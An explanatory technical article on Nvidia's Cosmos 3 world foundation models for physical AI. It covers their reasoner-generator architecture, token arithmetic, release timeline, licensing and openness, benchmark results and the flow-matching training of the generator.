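# Nvidia Cosmos 3: a world model for synthetic data and physical reasoning

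## What Cosmos 3 is and the ideas behind it

Cosmos 3 is a family of AI models that Nvidia began releasing in June 2026 for robots, self-driving vehicles and camera systems in places such as factories. The industry calls this field *physical AI*, meaning AI that perceives the physical world and acts in it. The main Cosmos 3 models can answer written questions about a filmed scene, generate video, predict how a robot's movement will affect the objects around it, and choose the robot's next movements. Nvidia calls them *world foundation models*, meaning large general models that predict how a scene will look and change, and that developers adapt to their own uses.

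Nvidia's case for such a model starts from a shortage of data. Its launch article, *How Cosmos 3 Helps Physical AI Think Before It Acts*, gives the example of a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. Developers would like to train self-driving cars to brake in this situation using thousands of recordings, but they have few, because test fleets encounter it only by chance and staging it with a real person would be irresponsible. Each recording also captures only one street, lighting condition, speed and driver reaction, so it cannot show what would have happened if the car had braked half a second later.

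Nvidia trained the models on 347.7 million general video clips, according to the technical report, *Cosmos 3* (2026). For collisions, near-collisions, hard braking and similar events on the road, it used a dashcam collection of a little over 24,000 videos. The ratio of about 14,000 to one is only a rough sign of how rare dangerous moments are, because the two collections serve different purposes in training.

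Robots also need a record of movement in a form they can repeat, which video doesn't provide. The internet has plenty of film of people clearing tables, but to learn to reach for a glass, grip it and set it down, a robot arm needs numbers such as joint angles, gripper positions and points along a path. Researchers often collect these by steering the arm through the task by hand, repeatedly. In Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model*, Ming-Yu Liu, the vice president who runs Nvidia's Cosmos Lab, said this kind of data separates Cosmos from an ordinary video generator.

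A world model could help with both shortages. It can generate versions of one real street recording at night, in rain, or with a child in place of an adult. It can also predict what the car's camera would have seen if the car had steered and braked differently. Engineers call such machine-made training examples *synthetic data*. Their value depends on their accuracy. If generated cars stop in a shorter distance than real ones, a driving system that learns from them will brake too late.

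### Tokens, attention and noise

Cosmos 3 breaks everything it handles into *tokens*, as chatbots do. A token is one unit of input or output, such as a piece of a word, a patch of video, a slice of sound, or one step of a robot's movement. The video encoder in Cosmos 3 turns a block of 32 by 32 pixels over four frames into one token, and the audio encoder turns each second of sound into 25 tokens. A second of 720p video at 24 frames per second therefore comes to roughly 5,400 tokens, which largely explains why video takes so much more computation to generate than a sentence.

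The network that processes the tokens is a *transformer*, a stack of layers in which each token's representation draws on other tokens. *Attention* is the calculation that determines how much each of those tokens counts. For every token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the other tokens' keys, converts the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. Suppose a user asks for a video of a red cup falling off a table. When the network processes a patch of video near the table's edge, a well-trained attention layer will give large weights to the words "red cup" and "falling" and to the patches that showed the cup a moment earlier, and very small weights to patches of wallpaper.

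A *vision-language model* takes images or video together with text and answers in text. For example, a user can give it a clip from a factory camera and ask where the forklift is heading. The model writes its answer one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. One half of Cosmos 3, which Nvidia calls the *reasoner*, is a vision-language model.

The other half, the *generator*, produces images, video, sound and movements by removing noise. In training, Nvidia mixes random noise into a real clip, and the network learns the direction from the noisy version back to the clean one. To make a new clip, the generator starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the user's text. The user can also supply part of the result, which the generator leaves unchanged. Given a photograph of parked cars and the sentence "a child runs out after a ball", the generator keeps the photograph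 and gradually turns the noise in the frames after it into a street with a child and a ball.

Cosmos 3 processes movements in the same way. An *action* token represents the change from one moment of video to the next. For a single robot arm, it encodes ten numbers: three for the shift in position, six for the rotation and one for how far the gripper is open. Because video and action tokens are in the same sequence, the generator can perform three tasks, depending on which tokens the user supplies clean and which it has to recover from noise.

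In *forward dynamics*, the user supplies the present view and a series of actions, and the generator predicts the resulting video. If the actions close a gripper too high on a wine glass and then lift, an accurate prediction shows the glass slipping or tipping. In *inverse dynamics*, the user supplies a video, such as one of an arm putting a plate into a rack, and the generator works out the actions that would account for it. This can provide action data for videos recorded without any. The third task is to act as a *policy*, the robotics term for a model that chooses a robot's next actions from its observations and instructions. The user supplies the view and an instruction such as "put the glass in the sink", and the generator produces the actions together with a video of their predicted result.

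### From three lines of models to one

Before Cosmos 3, Nvidia split most of this work among separate lines of models, which its fact sheet *LLM Info* (August 2026) still lists. Cosmos Predict generated video from text, an image or earlier video. Cosmos Transfer took a control video, such as a depth map or outlines, and generated realistic video that followed it. Cosmos Reason was a vision-language model that answered questions about video and wrote out its reasoning. A team worried about pedestrians between parked cars might have used Reason to search its recordings for near misses, Transfer to redraw a simulated street at dusk, and Predict to continue a scene from a single frame. The last versions before the merger were Predict 2.5, Transfer 2.5 and Reason 2. Developers can still download them, but Nvidia directs new work to Cosmos 3 and gives some of the old code only limited maintenance.

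Cosmos 3 takes over the functions of these older Cosmos models, but major parts of it come from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its Nano and Super versions start from the weights of Alibaba's vision-language model Qwen3-VL, and the encoder that turns video into tokens for the generator comes from Alibaba's Wan 2.2. The older Cosmos models supplied some training material. For instance, Nvidia used Transfer 2.5 to vary the look of simulated crashes, then trained the reasoner on the resulting videos to predict which pairs of vehicles would collide.

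*Cosmos 3* uses the example of a home robot clearing a dining table to argue for merging separate models into one. With separate models, a vision-language model finds the dishes and writes a plan, an action model turns the plan into arm movements, and a forward dynamics model simulates those movements so that the system can evaluate them. Nvidia calls this arrangement "suboptimal and computationally wasteful" because, it says, the abilities depend on one another. Understanding a scene requires foreseeing how it may develop, and generating a believable future requires a structured picture of the present. A network trained on all the tasks can share what it learns between them. Nvidia adds in a guide for developers that a team no longer has to connect several models and coordinate several software pipelines.

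The practical benefit is easy to accept, but the network's design only partly supports the claim about mutual dependence. The generator draws on the reasoner's tokens in every layer, so video generation can use whatever the reasoner has computed about the scene. The reasoner does not draw on the generator's tokens. When Cosmos 3 answers a question in text, the generator's weights are not used and the model works like any other vision-language model. It does not simulate where the forklift will go before answering. A developer who wants that has to generate the video first and then feed it back in as input.

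### Releases and models

Nvidia (2026) announced Cosmos 3 on 16 March 2026 at GTC, its developer conference, in San Jose. It promised the first world foundation model to unify synthetic world generation, physical reasoning and action simulation. The model was not yet available to download. Nvidia said it was "expected to come soon" but did not give its sizes or a release date. At the time, it was easy to miss that the model was unavailable, as The Decoder's *GTC 2026* (2026) listed it among the models Nvidia had unveiled.

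Eleven weeks later, on 1 June at GTC Taipei, Nvidia (2026) released Cosmos 3 Nano and Cosmos 3 Super and described a smaller model, Cosmos 3 Edge, as "coming soon". (Nvidia's fact sheet dates the release to 31 May, presumably because it was still that day in California.) Edge followed on 16 July, when Nvidia presented it in Japan, as SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia launches Cosmos 3 Edge model and expands its physical AI push* (2026) reported. By August Nvidia had added a robot policy the size of Edge and faster versions of its image and video generators that remove the noise in only four steps.

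The newest Cosmos models date from 5 November. *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation* (Joshi, 2026) introduced versions of Nano that generate a scene piece by piece while a person, a policy or a simulator keeps sending new commands. Nvidia has since released models that are built on Cosmos but are not part of the family. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) presented one of these on 9 November, a robot control model called GR00T 2 that also predicts the results of its actions. The list of highlights that Nvidia published at GTC in Washington on 1 December includes GR00T 2 but no new Cosmos model.

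The table below combines Nvidia's August fact sheet with the technical report on the November models, *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026). Parameters are the numbers in a network that training adjusts. DROID is a public collection of recordings from one type of single-arm robot.

| Model | Parameters | Available from | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3-Edge | 4 billion | July 2026 | General model for computers on board a robot, vehicle or camera |
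| Cosmos3-Nano | 16 billion | June 2026 | General model that fits on a workstation |
| Cosmos3-Super | 64 billion | June 2026 | General model for data centres, with the highest quality |
| Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image | 64 billion | June 2026 | Images from text |
| Cosmos3-Super-Image2Video | 64 billion | June 2026 | Video from a starting image |
| Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image-4Step and -Image2Video-4Step | 64 billion | By August 2026 | Faster versions of the two models above |
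| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy-DROID | 16 billion | June 2026 | Control of a DROID robot arm |
| Cosmos3-Edge-Policy-DROID | 4 billion | By August 2026 | The same, in a smaller model |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Sim-Bimanual | 16 billion | November 2026 | Interactive prediction of camera movement and robot manipulation |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Sim-Transfer | 16 billion | November 2026 | Interactive video that follows a simulator's output |
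| Cosmos3-Nano-Transfer-Auto and -Sim-Auto | 16 billion | November 2026 | Driving scenes from several cameras at once, with lidar (laser distance measurement) |

Each general model has about twice as many parameters as the transformer it is based on, because the reasoner and the generator each have their own set. That transformer has 8 billion parameters for Nano and 32 billion for Super.

Most of the rows are specialists, so Cosmos 3 is only partly one model for everything. Developers still download one model to control a robot arm and another to get the best video. But Nvidia has changed how it makes specialists since Predict, Transfer and Reason. It made the three released in June by training the general model further, without changing its architecture. Other teams can do the same for their own robots and cameras.

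### What is open and what is not

Nvidia advertises Cosmos 3 as "fully open", and much of it is. Anyone can download the weights, the code for training and running the models, and the recipes for adapting them. Nvidia has also published five datasets made in simulation, covering robots, driving, digital humans, warehouses and physical interactions between objects. It also released a benchmark, Cosmos-HUE, in which people judge generated videos by answering yes-or-no questions, each about a single fact.

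The models, datasets and benchmark are all released under the Linux Foundation's OpenMDW-1.1 licence, which permits people to use, modify, redistribute and deploy them. eWeek's *Nvidia Cosmos 3 Brings Open Weights to Robotics* (2026) notes that users must keep the licence notices and are responsible for clearing any rights that others hold in the material. Older Cosmos models may carry different licences.

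The five datasets released with Cosmos 3 are all synthetic, and most of the real footage used in training is not in the release. The generator's pre-training started from 7.8 billion raw images and 3 billion raw videos, which Nvidia says came from "diverse data sources". For the reasoner, Nvidia took about 1.1 million driving videos from its internal logs and labelled them automatically. Some of the real data, including the DROID recordings, was already public. Nvidia has also made other real data public, such as the 100,000 hours of video from wearable cameras that formed part of the training data for GR00T 2.

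An outside team can run, adapt and inspect Cosmos 3, but it cannot repeat the original training. It also cannot check whether the training data included clips from a test, or closely related ones, which matters for any benchmark that uses public video. Users have a duty to clear rights, which is awkward because they cannot see whose footage was used in training. eWeek calls the family "open-weight", which is narrower than Nvidia's term and more accurate.

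### Nvidia's interest and the Cosmos Coalition

Nvidia gives these models away and sells the chips they run on. Its fact sheet lists three generations of graphics processors that Cosmos 3 supports, all of them Nvidia's. Rev Lebaredian, the company's vice president for simulation technologies, openly made the connection in Nvidia's *Into the Omniverse*, a post from the week after the March announcement, saying "compute is data". The Decoder described the strategy as turning the data problem of robotics into a computing problem. A carmaker can generate a million scenes with pedestrians instead of using cars and drivers to record them, but this takes a great deal of processor time, and Nvidia is the leading supplier of the processors.

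Liu told Axios that another motive for openness is that hardware makers can adapt an open model to their own machines, and Nvidia can bring later versions closer to what the industry needs. Neither motive is a reason to doubt synthetic data itself, but Nvidia gains most if developers come to rely on it, and Nvidia also ran most of the early tests. eWeek advised readers to treat the launch rankings as Nvidia's claims until they could check them against the leaderboards or independent evaluations.

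Nvidia also announced the Nvidia Cosmos Coalition at the launch, whose members contribute models, research and evaluation methods. The founders are Agile Robots, Generalist and Skild AI, which work on robots and the models that control them, and Black Forest Labs, LTX and Runway, which make image and video generators. In return, they can use Cosmos technology and train on DGX Cloud, Nvidia's rented computing service. According to SiliconANGLE, more than 20 Japanese companies said in July that they intended to join, including the robot makers FANUC, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries, as well as Sony, Hitachi and Honda's research arm.

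## How one network reasons and generates

Suppose an engineer gives Cosmos 3 a photograph of a warehouse aisle and the text "the forklift turns left", and wants a video of the turn with sound. One half of the model, the reasoner, processes the text, and the other half, the generator, makes the frames and sound. *Cosmos 3* describes the steps in enough detail to follow this request through the network and check some of the arithmetic.

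### From pixels and sound to tokens

A transformer processes lists of numbers that all have the same length, so an encoder first converts every kind of input into that form. Cosmos 3 has two encoders for pictures, one for each half of the model.

The reasoner's image encoder is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into squares, here 16 by 16 pixels, and treats each square as a token. A second small network merges the tokens in blocks of two by two, so each token that reaches the reasoner covers 32 by 32 pixels. The encoder learned from images paired with text, so its tokens carry the kind of information a caption might mention, such as that a patch belongs to a forklift or that the forks are raised. For video, Cosmos 3 also inserts written timestamps between the frames.

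The generator has to produce pixels, so its encoder must preserve details of appearance such as the shade of the paint and the reflections on the floor. Nvidia uses the encoder from Alibaba's Wan 2.2 and keeps it frozen, so training never changes its weights. The encoder is part of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks in which one compresses a video and the other reconstructs it. Most tokens cover 32 by 32 pixels over four frames, but the encoder compresses the first frame alone, so a single photograph can exactly fill the first compressed frame of a video.

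A 189-frame clip at 24 frames per second lasts just under eight seconds. The first frame becomes one compressed frame and the other 188 become 47, making 48. At 832 by 480 pixels, each compressed frame has 26 columns and 15 rows of tokens, or 390 tokens. The clip therefore has 48 × 390 = 18,720 tokens.

The sound encoder, also frozen, takes stereo sound with 48,000 samples per second and makes one token from every 1,920 samples, or 25 tokens per second. The forklift clip needs about 197 sound tokens, roughly one per cent as many as its pictures need. Actions go through their own small layers, with separate weights for each type of robot or vehicle. Cosmos 3 also adds a learned list of numbers to every token that isn't text, to mark its type.

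Nvidia trained the generator on sequences of at most 74,000 tokens. Three clips like this one take 56,160, and a fourth would raise the total to 74,880 before counting any text. Accordingly, *Cosmos 3* gives three as the largest number of 480p clips of this length that the model can generate in one batch. At 720p a compressed frame has about 900 tokens, so one 189-frame clip takes about 43,000 and a second does not fit. The same limit explains why Nvidia trained on clips of up to 400 frames at 480p but only 300 at 720p, where 400 frames would take about 91,000 tokens.

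### The order of the tokens

For every task, Cosmos 3 arranges the tokens in one sequence with a fixed order. The reasoner's tokens come first, made up of the text and any images from the vision transformer. Two special markers follow, one that ends the text and one that begins generation. The generator's tokens come last. Among these, the clean tokens supplied by the user come before the noisy tokens that the generator must recover. Within each of these two groups, the order is pictures, sound, then actions.

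The forklift request becomes the text, the two markers, 390 clean tokens for the photograph, 18,330 noisy tokens for the other 47 compressed frames, and about 197 noisy tokens for the sound. The generator removes the noise in 50 steps by default. The second half of the VAE then turns the picture tokens into frames, and a matching decoder turns the sound tokens into a soundtrack.

The same weights perform other tasks when different tokens are clean and noisy. The table lists the main arrangements.

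| Task | Reasoner's tokens | Clean generator tokens | Noisy generator tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | Text and pictures | None | None |
| Image from text | Text | None | One compressed frame |
| Video from text | Text | None | All frames, and sound if wanted |
| Video from a photograph | Text | First frame | Later frames, and sound if wanted |
| Continuation of a video | Text | First few frames | Later frames, and sound if wanted |
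| Video transfer | Text | A whole control video | A whole realistic video |
| Forward dynamics | Text | Present view and actions | Future frames |
| Inverse dynamics | Text | A whole video | Actions |
| Policy | Text | Present view | Actions and future frames |

For the first task, the engineer might ask how many pallets the forklift is carrying. The sequence then has no generator tokens. For video transfer, the engineer could supply a depth-map video of the aisle, in which each pixel records a distance, and get a realistic warehouse video that follows it. This takes twice as many picture tokens, 37,440 for a clip of the same size, because the control video is as long as the output.

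The three action tasks apply to the example if the camera is mounted on the forklift, because the actions then describe the camera's own movement, as they do for a car. The generator could predict the view for a given steering path, infer the steering from a recording, or propose the steering itself. But Nvidia trained it on driving logs from cars, and a forklift steers with its rear wheels, so a developer would need to check the results before relying on them.

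In the sequences that *Cosmos 3* defines for generation, the reasoner's part contains only text, so the engineer's photograph enters only through the VAE. (The architecture also allows images from the vision transformer in the reasoner's part.) If the forklift is facing the camera, the driver's left is on the right side of the picture, and the text alone doesn't make clear whether the engineer means the driver's left or the picture's left.

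A rewriting step, which Nvidia calls prompt upsampling, can settle this in advance. Its main purpose is to make a short request resemble the captions in the generator's training data, which were long descriptions divided into fixed fields. The reasoner first works as an ordinary vision-language model. It receives the photograph, the sentence, a template and an instruction to treat the photograph as "definitive visual ground truth". It fills in the objects, layout, lighting and camera position, a timeline of events, and the accompanying sounds. For the forklift, it might write that the truck swings towards the right edge of the frame after two seconds. This description, which includes what the reasoner recognised in the photograph, then replaces the original sentence in a second pass, where the generator produces the video.

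### Two sets of weights that meet in attention

Nvidia calls the design a *mixture-of-transformers*. Each layer has two complete sets of weights, one for the reasoner's tokens and one for the generator's. Each set includes its own weights for computing queries, keys and values, its own normalisation steps (which keep the numbers in a suitable range) and its own feed-forward network (which processes each token separately after attention). The two kinds of token affect one another only in attention.

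Two equations set out the rule. The subscript *R* stands for the reasoner's tokens and *G* for the generator's, while *Q*, *K* and *V* are their queries, keys and values, and *O* is the result of attention:

$$O_R = \mathrm{Attn}_{\text{causal}}(Q_R,\; K_R,\; V_R)$$

$$O_G = \mathrm{Attn}_{\text{full}}(Q_G,\; [K_R; K_G],\; [V_R; V_G])$$

The square brackets join two lists end to end. "Causal" means that a token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, and "full" means that it draws on every token in the lists. In a sequence of three text tokens followed by two video tokens, the first text token draws only on itself, the second on two tokens and the third on three. Both video tokens draw on all five, including each other.

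The first equation contains no generator tokens, so the reasoner still predicts each piece of text from what came before, as Qwen3-VL, the model it came from, learned to do. This also lets the model process the text once when it makes a video and reuse the result at every step. The generator's tokens start as pure noise and change at each of the 50 steps. If the text depended on them, the internal representation of the word "forklift" would change each time too, and the model would have to process the text again.

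The generator needs both lists. It gets the direction of the turn from the text, and it gets what the forklift looks like, where it was a moment ago and where it is going from the other picture tokens. Its attention works both forwards and backwards in time because no frame is finished before the others, so later frames can help correct earlier ones. For example, a forklift that must be in the next aisle at the end of the clip has to start turning early enough to get there.

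One general attention routine can apply both rules, but it wastes computation on pairs of tokens that the rules exclude. Nvidia's engineers gave each rule its own calculation, which made Nano train 22 per cent faster.

In many earlier video generators, a separate text encoder passes on only its final output. Cosmos 3 connects its reasoner and generator layer by layer, so the generator can also use the reasoner's intermediate results. Each layer in one half works with the corresponding layer in the other, and both halves have the same number of layers, 36 in Nano and 64 in Super. The drawback is that a team can't pair a small reasoner with a large video generator within a Cosmos 3 model, as it could by linking separate models.

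To make Nano and Super, Nvidia trained the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL further as reasoners, then copied the resulting weights into the generator's half as a starting point. This second set of weights doubles the number of parameters but not the computation per token, because each token passes through only one set. A video token in Nano takes about as much computation as in an 8-billion-parameter model, apart from the extra attention to the text, but the weights take up twice as much memory.

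The basic design predates Cosmos 3. In 2025, *Mixture-of-Transformers*, by Liang and colleagues, introduced separate weights for separate kinds of data. BAGEL, a model from the same year, used a similar layer structure to both understand and generate pictures. Nvidia says that Cosmos 3 differs from BAGEL in how it was trained, how it represents time, and the range of things it can do.

### One clock for pictures, sound and movement

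Attention alone ignores the order of tokens. If the tokens for the start and end of the turn swapped places, the generator would still compute the same result for each. Cosmos 3 therefore encodes each token's position using a method called rotary position embedding. The network rotates pairs of numbers within every query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. When it compares a query with a key, the result depends on the difference between their angles, and therefore on the distance between the tokens.

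Every token has a time, row and column position. Text tokens have the same number for all three. Picture tokens have their row and column in the frame, counted from zero. Sound and action tokens have a time, with row and column set to zero. In video transfer, the control video and the generated one use the same coordinates, so a patch of a depth map has the same position as the patch of realistic video that should match it.

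Qwen3-VL counts time in tokens, which works for video alone but fails when video and sound are combined. Suppose the driver sounds the horn two seconds into the forklift clip. By then there have been 50 sound tokens but only 12 compressed frames. Counting tokens would give the horn the same time position as the fiftieth compressed frame, which would come more than eight seconds in, after the clip has ended.

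Cosmos 3 solves this by giving different kinds of token steps of different lengths:

$$\text{step} = \frac{6}{\text{tokens per second}}$$

The 6 is the number of compressed frames per second in Nvidia's most common training video, which runs at 24 frames per second before fourfold compression. A 30-frame-per-second video has 30 ÷ 4 = 7.5 compressed frames per second, which gives 6 ÷ 7.5 = 0.8.

| Kind of token | Tokens per second | Step | Position after two seconds |
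|---|---|---|---|
| Video at 24 frames per second | 6 | 1 | 12 × 1 = 12 |
| Video at 30 frames per second | 7.5 | 0.8 | 15 × 0.8 = 12 |
| Sound | 25 | 0.24 | 50 × 0.24 = 12 |
| Robot actions at 15 per second | 15 | 0.4 | 30 × 0.4 = 12 |

Two seconds is always 12 units, so the horn and the frames that show the driver pressing it end up at the same position.

Nvidia tested the effect on video alone by training four versions of Nano. One had no information about the frame rate, one had the rate and duration written into the text, one had the adjusted steps, and one had both. The researchers then generated five-second clips from the captions of real videos at 10, 15, 24 and 30 frames per second, about 100 at each rate, and made each clip three times from different random starts. A motion score measured whether the amount of movement matched that of real videos at the same rate and stayed consistent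 across the three attempts. The version without any control scored 0.66 out of 1, text alone 0.72, adjusted steps alone 0.74, and the combination 0.76. Picture quality hardly differed between the versions.

Cosmos 3 uses the combination. The experiment supports that choice, although it measured only the amount of movement, not whether the movement was correct. It also included no sound or actions, so it did not test how well the horn lines up with the picture, the problem that makes a common clock necessary.

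When Nvidia gave the first video tokens time positions directly after the text, the opening frames came out with oversaturated colours and a checkerboard pattern, especially in larger models such as Super. The researchers suspect that the network could not clearly separate the last text token from the first frame because their time positions were almost identical. They now add 15,000 to the time position of every generator token, and the larger distance removed the problem.

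The shift is the same for all generator tokens, so it does not change the distances between them. On the video's clock, 15,000 units equal about 42 minutes, while the whole forklift clip spans only 47 units. Every frame is therefore almost the same distance from the text. *Cosmos 3* does not compare different gap lengths, so the choice of 15,000 and the explanation for the artifacts both rest on the researchers' judgement.

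### One network or several linked ones

Nvidia argues that understanding and generation depend on each other and therefore belong in one network. To find out how much the reasoner helps the generator, it trained two models with Nano's architecture. One used the original Qwen3-VL as its reasoner, and the other used the Cosmos 3 reasoner, which is Qwen3-VL after Nvidia's further training on physical scenes. Nvidia trained both generators from scratch for 90,000 steps on 256 processors, using clips of up to 200 frames at 256p and 480p.

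The researchers scored the results on PAIBench-G, a set of 1,044 prompts for generating video of physical scenes. Its domain scores assess content in areas such as driving and robotics, and its quality score covers traits such as sharpness and smooth motion.

| PAIBench-G score | Video from text: Qwen3-VL | Video from text: Cosmos 3 reasoner | Video from an image: Qwen3-VL | Video from an image: Cosmos 3 reasoner |
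|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 66.5 | 71.3 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| Self-driving vehicles | 52.6 | 54.9 | 59.8 | 59.4 |
| Industry | 77.4 | 78.4 | 84.0 | 84.8 |
| Humans | 74.0 | 76.2 | 78.3 | 79.3 |
| Physics | 88.7 | 89.2 | 91.4 | 91.6 |
| Common sense | 80.5 | 81.2 | 89.7 | 89.0 |
| All domains | 73.7 | 75.7 | 80.0 | 80.8 |
| Visual quality | 73.0 | 73.0 | 78.0 | 78.1 |

The Cosmos 3 reasoner helped most with robots, where the score rose by 4.8 points for video from text and by 3 points for video from an image. Most other gains were small. In the text, Nvidia reports a 0.7-point gain in common sense for video from an image, but its table shows a 0.7-point fall, from 89.7 to 89.0. The score for self-driving vehicles also fell slightly. Each version was trained only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

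The overall gain may be smaller for video generated from an image because the reasoner helps mainly through its representation of the text. The image already provides the appearance of the robot and its surroundings, so the text matters less. The visual quality scores barely changed, which is consistent with this explanation.

The experiment shows that a reasoner trained on physical scenes helps the generator more than one without that training. Both versions had the same unified architecture, so the experiment does not compare one network with several linked ones. A direct test would keep the reasoner and training data the same, connect the reasoner to a separate generator through its final output or written descriptions alone, and compare the resulting videos with the unified model's. *Cosmos 3* reports no such test. Its comparisons with other companies' specialist models can't replace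 one, because those models also differ in size and training data.

There is less evidence that learning to generate video improves the reasoner, as it should if the two abilities depend on each other. The reasoner's weights stayed frozen during the generator's pre-training, and it never uses the generator's tokens when it answers. Generated videos did help train the reasoner, because its training data included 13,500 answers from people who had judged about 1,000 generated clips, for example on whether the movement was plausible. But any separate vision-language model could have learned from the same answers.

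The best evidence for sharing one network comes from tasks within the generator. Nvidia's researchers trained Edge, the smallest model, on PushT, a simple task of pushing a T-shaped block onto a target. They compared three copies, each trained on one action task for 2,000 steps, with a single copy trained on all three tasks for 6,000 steps. The jointly trained copy covered 77.3 per cent of the target on average, against 74.1 per cent for the copy trained only on that task. Its error in working out actions from video was 72 per cent lower than the specialist's. It was slightly worse at predicting future frames, scoring 26.2 decibels against 27.1 for similarity to the real frames.

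The total amount of training was the same, so the comparison is fair for a developer who can only do a fixed amount of training. Part of the gain could come from the shared weights getting three times as many updates as the weights in any one specialist. Even so, the single model did two of the three jobs better, which is a reason to combine the action tasks, at least on an exercise this simple, but is not evidence that the reasoner belongs in the same network.

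In practice, the reasoner and generator still work much like separate programs. Nvidia's code repository presents them as two "runtime surfaces" with their own inputs and outputs. Serving software that already supported Qwen3-VL can run the Nano and Super reasoners with few changes, while the generator uses different software. Nvidia promises that developers need not coordinate several models. This is true for the generator's many tasks, but a request that begins with prompt upsampling still has two stages, and the first passes a written description to the second.

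The first stage can use a model other than Cosmos 3. When Nvidia's researchers tested the generator on their video benchmarks, they had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rewrite the prompts. The video scores Nvidia published for Cosmos 3 therefore came from both models.

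## How the generator was trained

The generator starts training as a copy of the reasoner's weights, which have never produced a picture. *Cosmos 3* describes two main training stages. Pre-training uses a very large collection of images, videos and sound. Mid-training uses a smaller, more carefully chosen collection and adds actions and control videos. In both stages, the network learns by removing noise.

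### Learning the direction from noise to clip

Researchers call this method *flow matching*. For each training example, the software takes the clean tokens, $x_0$, draws random noise of the same size, $\epsilon$, and mixes the two according to a noise level $\sigma$ between 0 and 1:

$$x_\sigma = \sigma\,\epsilon + (1-\sigma)\,x_0$$

At $\sigma = 0$ the mixture is the clean clip, and at $\sigma = 1$ it is pure noise. In between, the mixture moves along a straight line, so it changes at the same rate everywhere. That rate is the velocity the network has to predict:

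$$v^* = \epsilon - x_0$$

The training penalty is the squared difference between the prediction and $v^*$. Tokens from clean inputs that the user would supply, such as a starting photograph, don't count towards it.

Suppose one value in the clean clip is 2 and the noise drawn for it is −1. At $\sigma = 0.5$ the mixture is 0.5, and the velocity is −1 − 2 = −3. A network that predicts −3 can recover the clean value by subtracting $\sigma$ times the velocity from the mixture, which gives 0.5 − 0.5 × (−3) = 2.

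A real generator can't do this in one step, because a huge number of different forklift videos could have produced an input that is almost pure noise. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is an average over all of them, which would look like a blur. The generator therefore takes a small step in the predicted direction and predicts again. Each step rules out some of the videos, so later predictions are sharper.

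The choice of noise level decides what the network practises. With a lot of noise it has to work out the layout of the scene and the course of the movement, and with a little it only has to repair texture. Nvidia first draws a number $t$ between 0 and 1, separately for images, video, sound and actions, and then shifts it towards more noise:

$$\sigma = \frac{s\,t}{1+(s-1)\,t}$$

Rearranging the formula gives $\sigma/(1-\sigma) = s \cdot t/(1-t)$, so the shift $s$ multiplies the ratio of noise to clip. At $t = 0.5$, the ratio is one to one without a shift. A shift of 5 makes it five to one, which is a noise level of 5/6, or about 0.83. A shift of 10 makes it ten to one, which is a noise level of about 0.91.

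| Resolution | Shift in pre-training | Noise level at t = 0.5 | Shift in mid-training | Noise level at t = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256p | 1 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 480p | 3 | 0.75 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 720p | 5 | 0.83 | 10 | 0.91 |

Higher-resolution videos need more noise during training because their neighbouring pixels are mostly similar. A forklift that covers 100 pixels at 256p covers about 1,500 at 720p, and averaging over more pixels cancels more of the noise. A noise level that hides the forklift at 256p therefore leaves it easy to see at 720p. Using the same level for both would give the network little training in composing a scene from pure noise, which is how every generated video begins.

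Averaging $n$ values reduces random noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so the square root of the ratio of pixel counts gives a rough estimate of the shift required. A 720p frame has 15 times as many pixels as a 256p frame, which gives a shift of about 3.9. The same calculation for 480p gives about 2.5. Nvidia's pre-training shifts are slightly higher, at 5 for 720p and 3 for 480p, but Nvidia does not derive them this way. It says only that it raised the shifts in mid-training to handle movement better and to reduce artifacts over time and at high resolution, and it publishes no comparison of different values.

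### Filtering the images and videos

For pre-training, Nvidia reduced 7.8 billion raw images to 767 million, about one in ten. It also turned 3 billion raw videos into 347.7 million clips. These counts don't show what share of the video was kept, because one video can yield many clips.

The software first split the videos wherever the scene changed, because a clip containing a scene change would teach the generator that one place can turn into another from one frame to the next. It then trimmed black borders and converted every clip to the same format.

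Nvidia next looked for near-duplicates, which are common on the web. An embedding model turned each image or clip into a list of numbers, with similar content getting similar numbers. Nvidia then sorted the images into 20,000 clusters and the clips into another 20,000, and looked for near-duplicates only within each cluster, because 400 million clips form about 80 million billion pairs, too many to compare. If the clusters are equal in size, this cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of 20,000, but it can miss near-duplicates that fall in different clusters.

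Nvidia's vision-language models then sorted everything into 47 categories and judged its quality. Images had to reach a minimum aesthetic score, and the filter discarded collages, watermarked pictures, pictures on a white background and sexual or other unsuitable material. Each video clip received three quality scores and about 100 yes-or-no tags for faults. Nvidia rejected clips with split screens, rotated pictures or no movement. It kept clips with text overlays, motion blur or compression noise for pre-training, which makes sense for a model that will later have to handle footage from cheap cameras.

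In the resulting video collection, 97.3 per cent of the clips are widescreen (16:9), compared with 52 per cent of the images. The generator accepts five aspect ratios, but very little of the pre-training footage is square or upright.

### Captions with fixed fields

Every training clip needs a text description, because the generator learns what words mean from these pairs. Nvidia found that captions in ordinary prose were usually correct but left things out. For example, "A yellow forklift turns left in a warehouse aisle" may be true of a clip that also shows a worker stepping out from behind a shelf. If captions regularly omit the worker, the generator learns that workers may appear even when the prompt doesn't mention them.

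Nvidia therefore replaced prose with a structured form in JSON format and used it in every training stage. Each subject in an image has fields for appearance, position, relative size, orientation, pose and relationship to other subjects. Other fields cover lighting, background, camera angle and any visible writing. For groups of people, the form also includes the number of arms, hands and fingers. The captioning model describes the four quarters of the image and its centre separately, which makes it less likely to miss something in a corner.

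Video captions add a timeline of actions, changes in each subject's state, camera movement, a description of the sound, and the clip's duration and frame rate. Nvidia fine-tuned two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to write the captions, one for images and one for videos. The video captioner processes eight frames per second, so the instant of an impact can fall between two frames.

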